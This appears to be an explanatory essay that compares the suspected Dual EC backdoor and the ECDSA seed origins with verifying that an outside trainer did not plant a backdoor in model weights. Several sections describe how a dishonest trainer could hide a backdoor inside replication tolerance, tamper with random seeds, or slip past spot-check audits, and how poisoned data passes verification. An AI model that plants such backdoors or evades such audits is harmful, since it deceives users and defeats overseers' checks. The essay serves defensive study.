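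The answer came in October 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the seeds were "just timestamps". Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how an internal research model at Anthropic traced the seeds to lrand48, an ordinary random-number function in the C programming libraries, started from a computer's clock. The model detected a pattern of zeros typical of that function, reconstructed the function's state from the seeds, and ran it backwards to recover ten starting times between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed of P-256 was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

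Readers can check Anthropic's claim by starting lrand48 at the same time and comparing the result. Valsorda confirmed the finding, and the prize money will go to charity.

A timestamp leaves its author some freedom, though much less than an arbitrary 160-bit seed. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so someone willing to set the computer's clock by hand could have tried enough starting times to find a one-in-a-million weakness. Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA* adds that the original software skipped some usable curves for unknown reasons, although Anthropic thinks malicious selection is implausible.

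To an outsider, a hidden criterion would look like skipping usable curves, but there can't have been many to skip in the P-256 run. About half of all seeds give no solution for b. If one in 270 of the remaining curves has a prime number of points, 1,842 candidates should include only three or four usable ones. The simplest explanation of all this is a programmer's quick script. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, whom Valsorda also cites, argue that the NSA would have needed a class of weak curves so large that other researchers would probably have found it in the 25 years since.

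None of this shows that Dual EC has no backdoor. The finding does not cover Q, and Infobae lists the base point of P-256, which Dual EC uses as P, among the things still unexplained. Valsorda is reassured about the curves by a difference between them and Q. A curve's seed is only the input to a hash, so anyone who discovered a weakness in a curve could exploit it, whereas only the holder of d can exploit Q.

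### What a trainer would have to fix

A trainer can give up free choices in the same way, but there are many more of them. For someone else to repeat a training run and get the same weights, the trainer has to fix every choice that affects them. The trainer can also publish a hash of the data and code beforehand, so that others can detect any later change.

- **Data.** Every example, and the order in which the run uses them.
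- **Code.** The training program, its settings, and the software libraries it calls.
- **Random numbers.** The seed for the starting weights and for anything else the program draws at random.
- **Order of computation.** The sequence in which the processors add up their results.

The last item matters because computers round, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split a sum among thousands of units, and the order can differ between machines or even between runs. The differences start tiny and can grow during training, so two runs may finish with different weights even when the trainer is honest.

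If a checker accepts small differences, a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor within them. The backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues, for example, consists of small changes that are hard to tell from random noise. If the tolerance were as large as that noise, the check could pass a backdoored model.

The random seed matters most for the theorems about models with random features, because the dishonest trainer in those theorems tampers only with the random draws. As with curves, the fix is for the trainer to commit to the data and code before an outsider supplies the seed. The trainer then cannot plant Goldwasser and colleagues' Fourier-feature backdoor or the one that Bogdanov and colleagues hid in a network's first layer.

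Even a trainer who could try many seeds would gain little. The Fourier-feature backdoor works only if the product of the key with every feature is very close to a whole number plus one half. If "very close" means within a twentieth, an honestly sampled feature meets this condition about one time in ten. For a key chosen in advance, the chance that a hundred features all meet it is about one in 10^100.

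### What checking costs

The simplest check is to repeat the whole training run, which at least doubles the computing. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, repeated runs exactly across three types of Nvidia graphics processor. In their method, the trainer computes with more digits than needed, rounds the results, and records how it rounded borderline cases so that the auditor can round them the same way. They tested the method on an image classifier with 23 million weights and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning study was about 110 times as large as that GPT-2 model.

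An auditor can save money by repeating only parts of the run. The trainer stores the weights at regular intervals, and the auditor recomputes a random selection of the stretches between them. This works against a trainer who faked much of the run, but a backdoor may need only one dishonest stretch. An auditor who repeats 20 of 1,000 stretches has a 2 percent chance of catching a single dishonest one, and would have to repeat 950 for a 95 percent chance. The first step, where the program draws the starting weights, takes little computation to repeat, so the auditor should check it every time.

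A zero-knowledge proof would let the auditor check a training run without repeating it or seeing the data. The trainer produces a short mathematical certificate that the weights follow from the committed data by the agreed method. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents such a system for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

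A less demanding option is special hardware that signs a record of the program it ran and the data it processed. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the signing key can forge the record. Dual EC's users were in a similarly uncomfortable position, because their security depended on a number they could not see.

### Poisoned data passes the check

A verified run proves that the agreed method, applied to the committed data, gives these weights, but it doesn't show whether the data are good. An honest trainer who unknowingly used Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would plant the backdoor too, and an auditor who repeated the run would get the same backdoored model and certify it.

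A zero-knowledge proof can make poisoning harder to detect, since it lets the trainer keep the data secret from the people who might look for the poison. But if someone later discovers the trigger, a commitment to the data is still useful, because investigators can search the committed documents for the trigger and perhaps find out who supplied them.

Verification also changes which backdoors the customer has to worry about. If the code, the random numbers and the arithmetic are all fixed, an attacker has to poison the data, and Kaneko's theorem rules out cryptographic protection for at least some kinds of poisoning. A verified run could therefore leave mainly backdoors that defenders have some chance of identifying.

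The check also has to cover the copy that customers use. Intruders changed Q in Juniper's source code after the company's designers had chosen its value. Customers can compare the hash of a model's weights with the one the auditor signed, but only if they have the weights rather than just access to a company's server.

### The two cases side by side

| | Dual EC's constant Q | A model from an outside trainer |
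|---|---|---|
| Does the public description reveal that a trapdoor is possible? | Yes, to anyone who works through the algebra | Usually not, because it describes the method and not what a particular run put into the weights |
| What does it take to replace the suspect part? | One hash, then updates to software and devices | Usually a new training run |
| How many users does one supplier reach? | Everyone who used the standard's points | Everyone whose product relies on the same weights |
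| Can years of public scrutiny help? | Yes, it exposed the trapdoor | Yes for the method and any published data, but for the weights only if the backdoor is one that efficient tests can find |

Dual EC does much better in the second row, yet NIST took until 2014 to act. Replacing Q would have required no other changes to the algorithm except to stored tables and self-test answers. In a neural network, a user who replaced a suspect random first layer would have to retrain all the later layers, because they were fitted to the old one. Cleaning methods can avoid this retraining for a few kinds of task, but not yet for language or photographs.

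Standards also get less scrutiny than they appear to. In *Standardization for the black hat*, also written in a saboteur's voice, Bernstein recalls that NIST's competition for a new hash function occupied 200 cryptographers for years. NIST published about a dozen other cryptographic documents in the same period. Reviewers caught a severe flaw in one proposed encryption method just before NIST would have standardized it, and they found an error in the security proofs of another only years after NIST had adopted it.

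A published constant doesn't change, so one check of Q is enough for everyone who uses it. Shumow and Ferguson's 2007 talk applied to every product that used the standard's points, including products built later. A company may replace a model within months, however, and findings about the old weights may not hold for the new ones, so each new training run needs its own check.

### Faults that nobody planted

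Hashing a seed would have removed the suspicion about d, but it would not have fixed the bias in Dual EC's output, which came from dropping only 16 bits and occurs even with an honestly made Q. Verified training has a similar limit. Repeating the run checks only whether the trainer did what was agreed. If the agreed data and method produce a model that gives bad advice or makes mistakes after tiny changes to an image, the repeated run will produce the same model.

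The theorems on undetectable backdoors apply only partly to unintended faults. Random testing misses rare behaviour whatever its cause. But the proofs that no cleverer test would do better rely on a secret key that somebody chose, and in ordinary training nobody holds such a key. An unintended fault may therefore leave traces that a good enough tool could find, though there is no proof that such a tool would find them.

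A scanner's success at finding planted backdoors is likewise only a partial guide to how well it will find unintended faults. A researcher who planted a trigger can check whether the scanner found it, but nobody has a list of right answers for unintended faults, and there may be no single trigger to find.

Without any change, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' method for linear tasks corrects a rare mistake just as well when training produced it by accident as when an attacker put it there.
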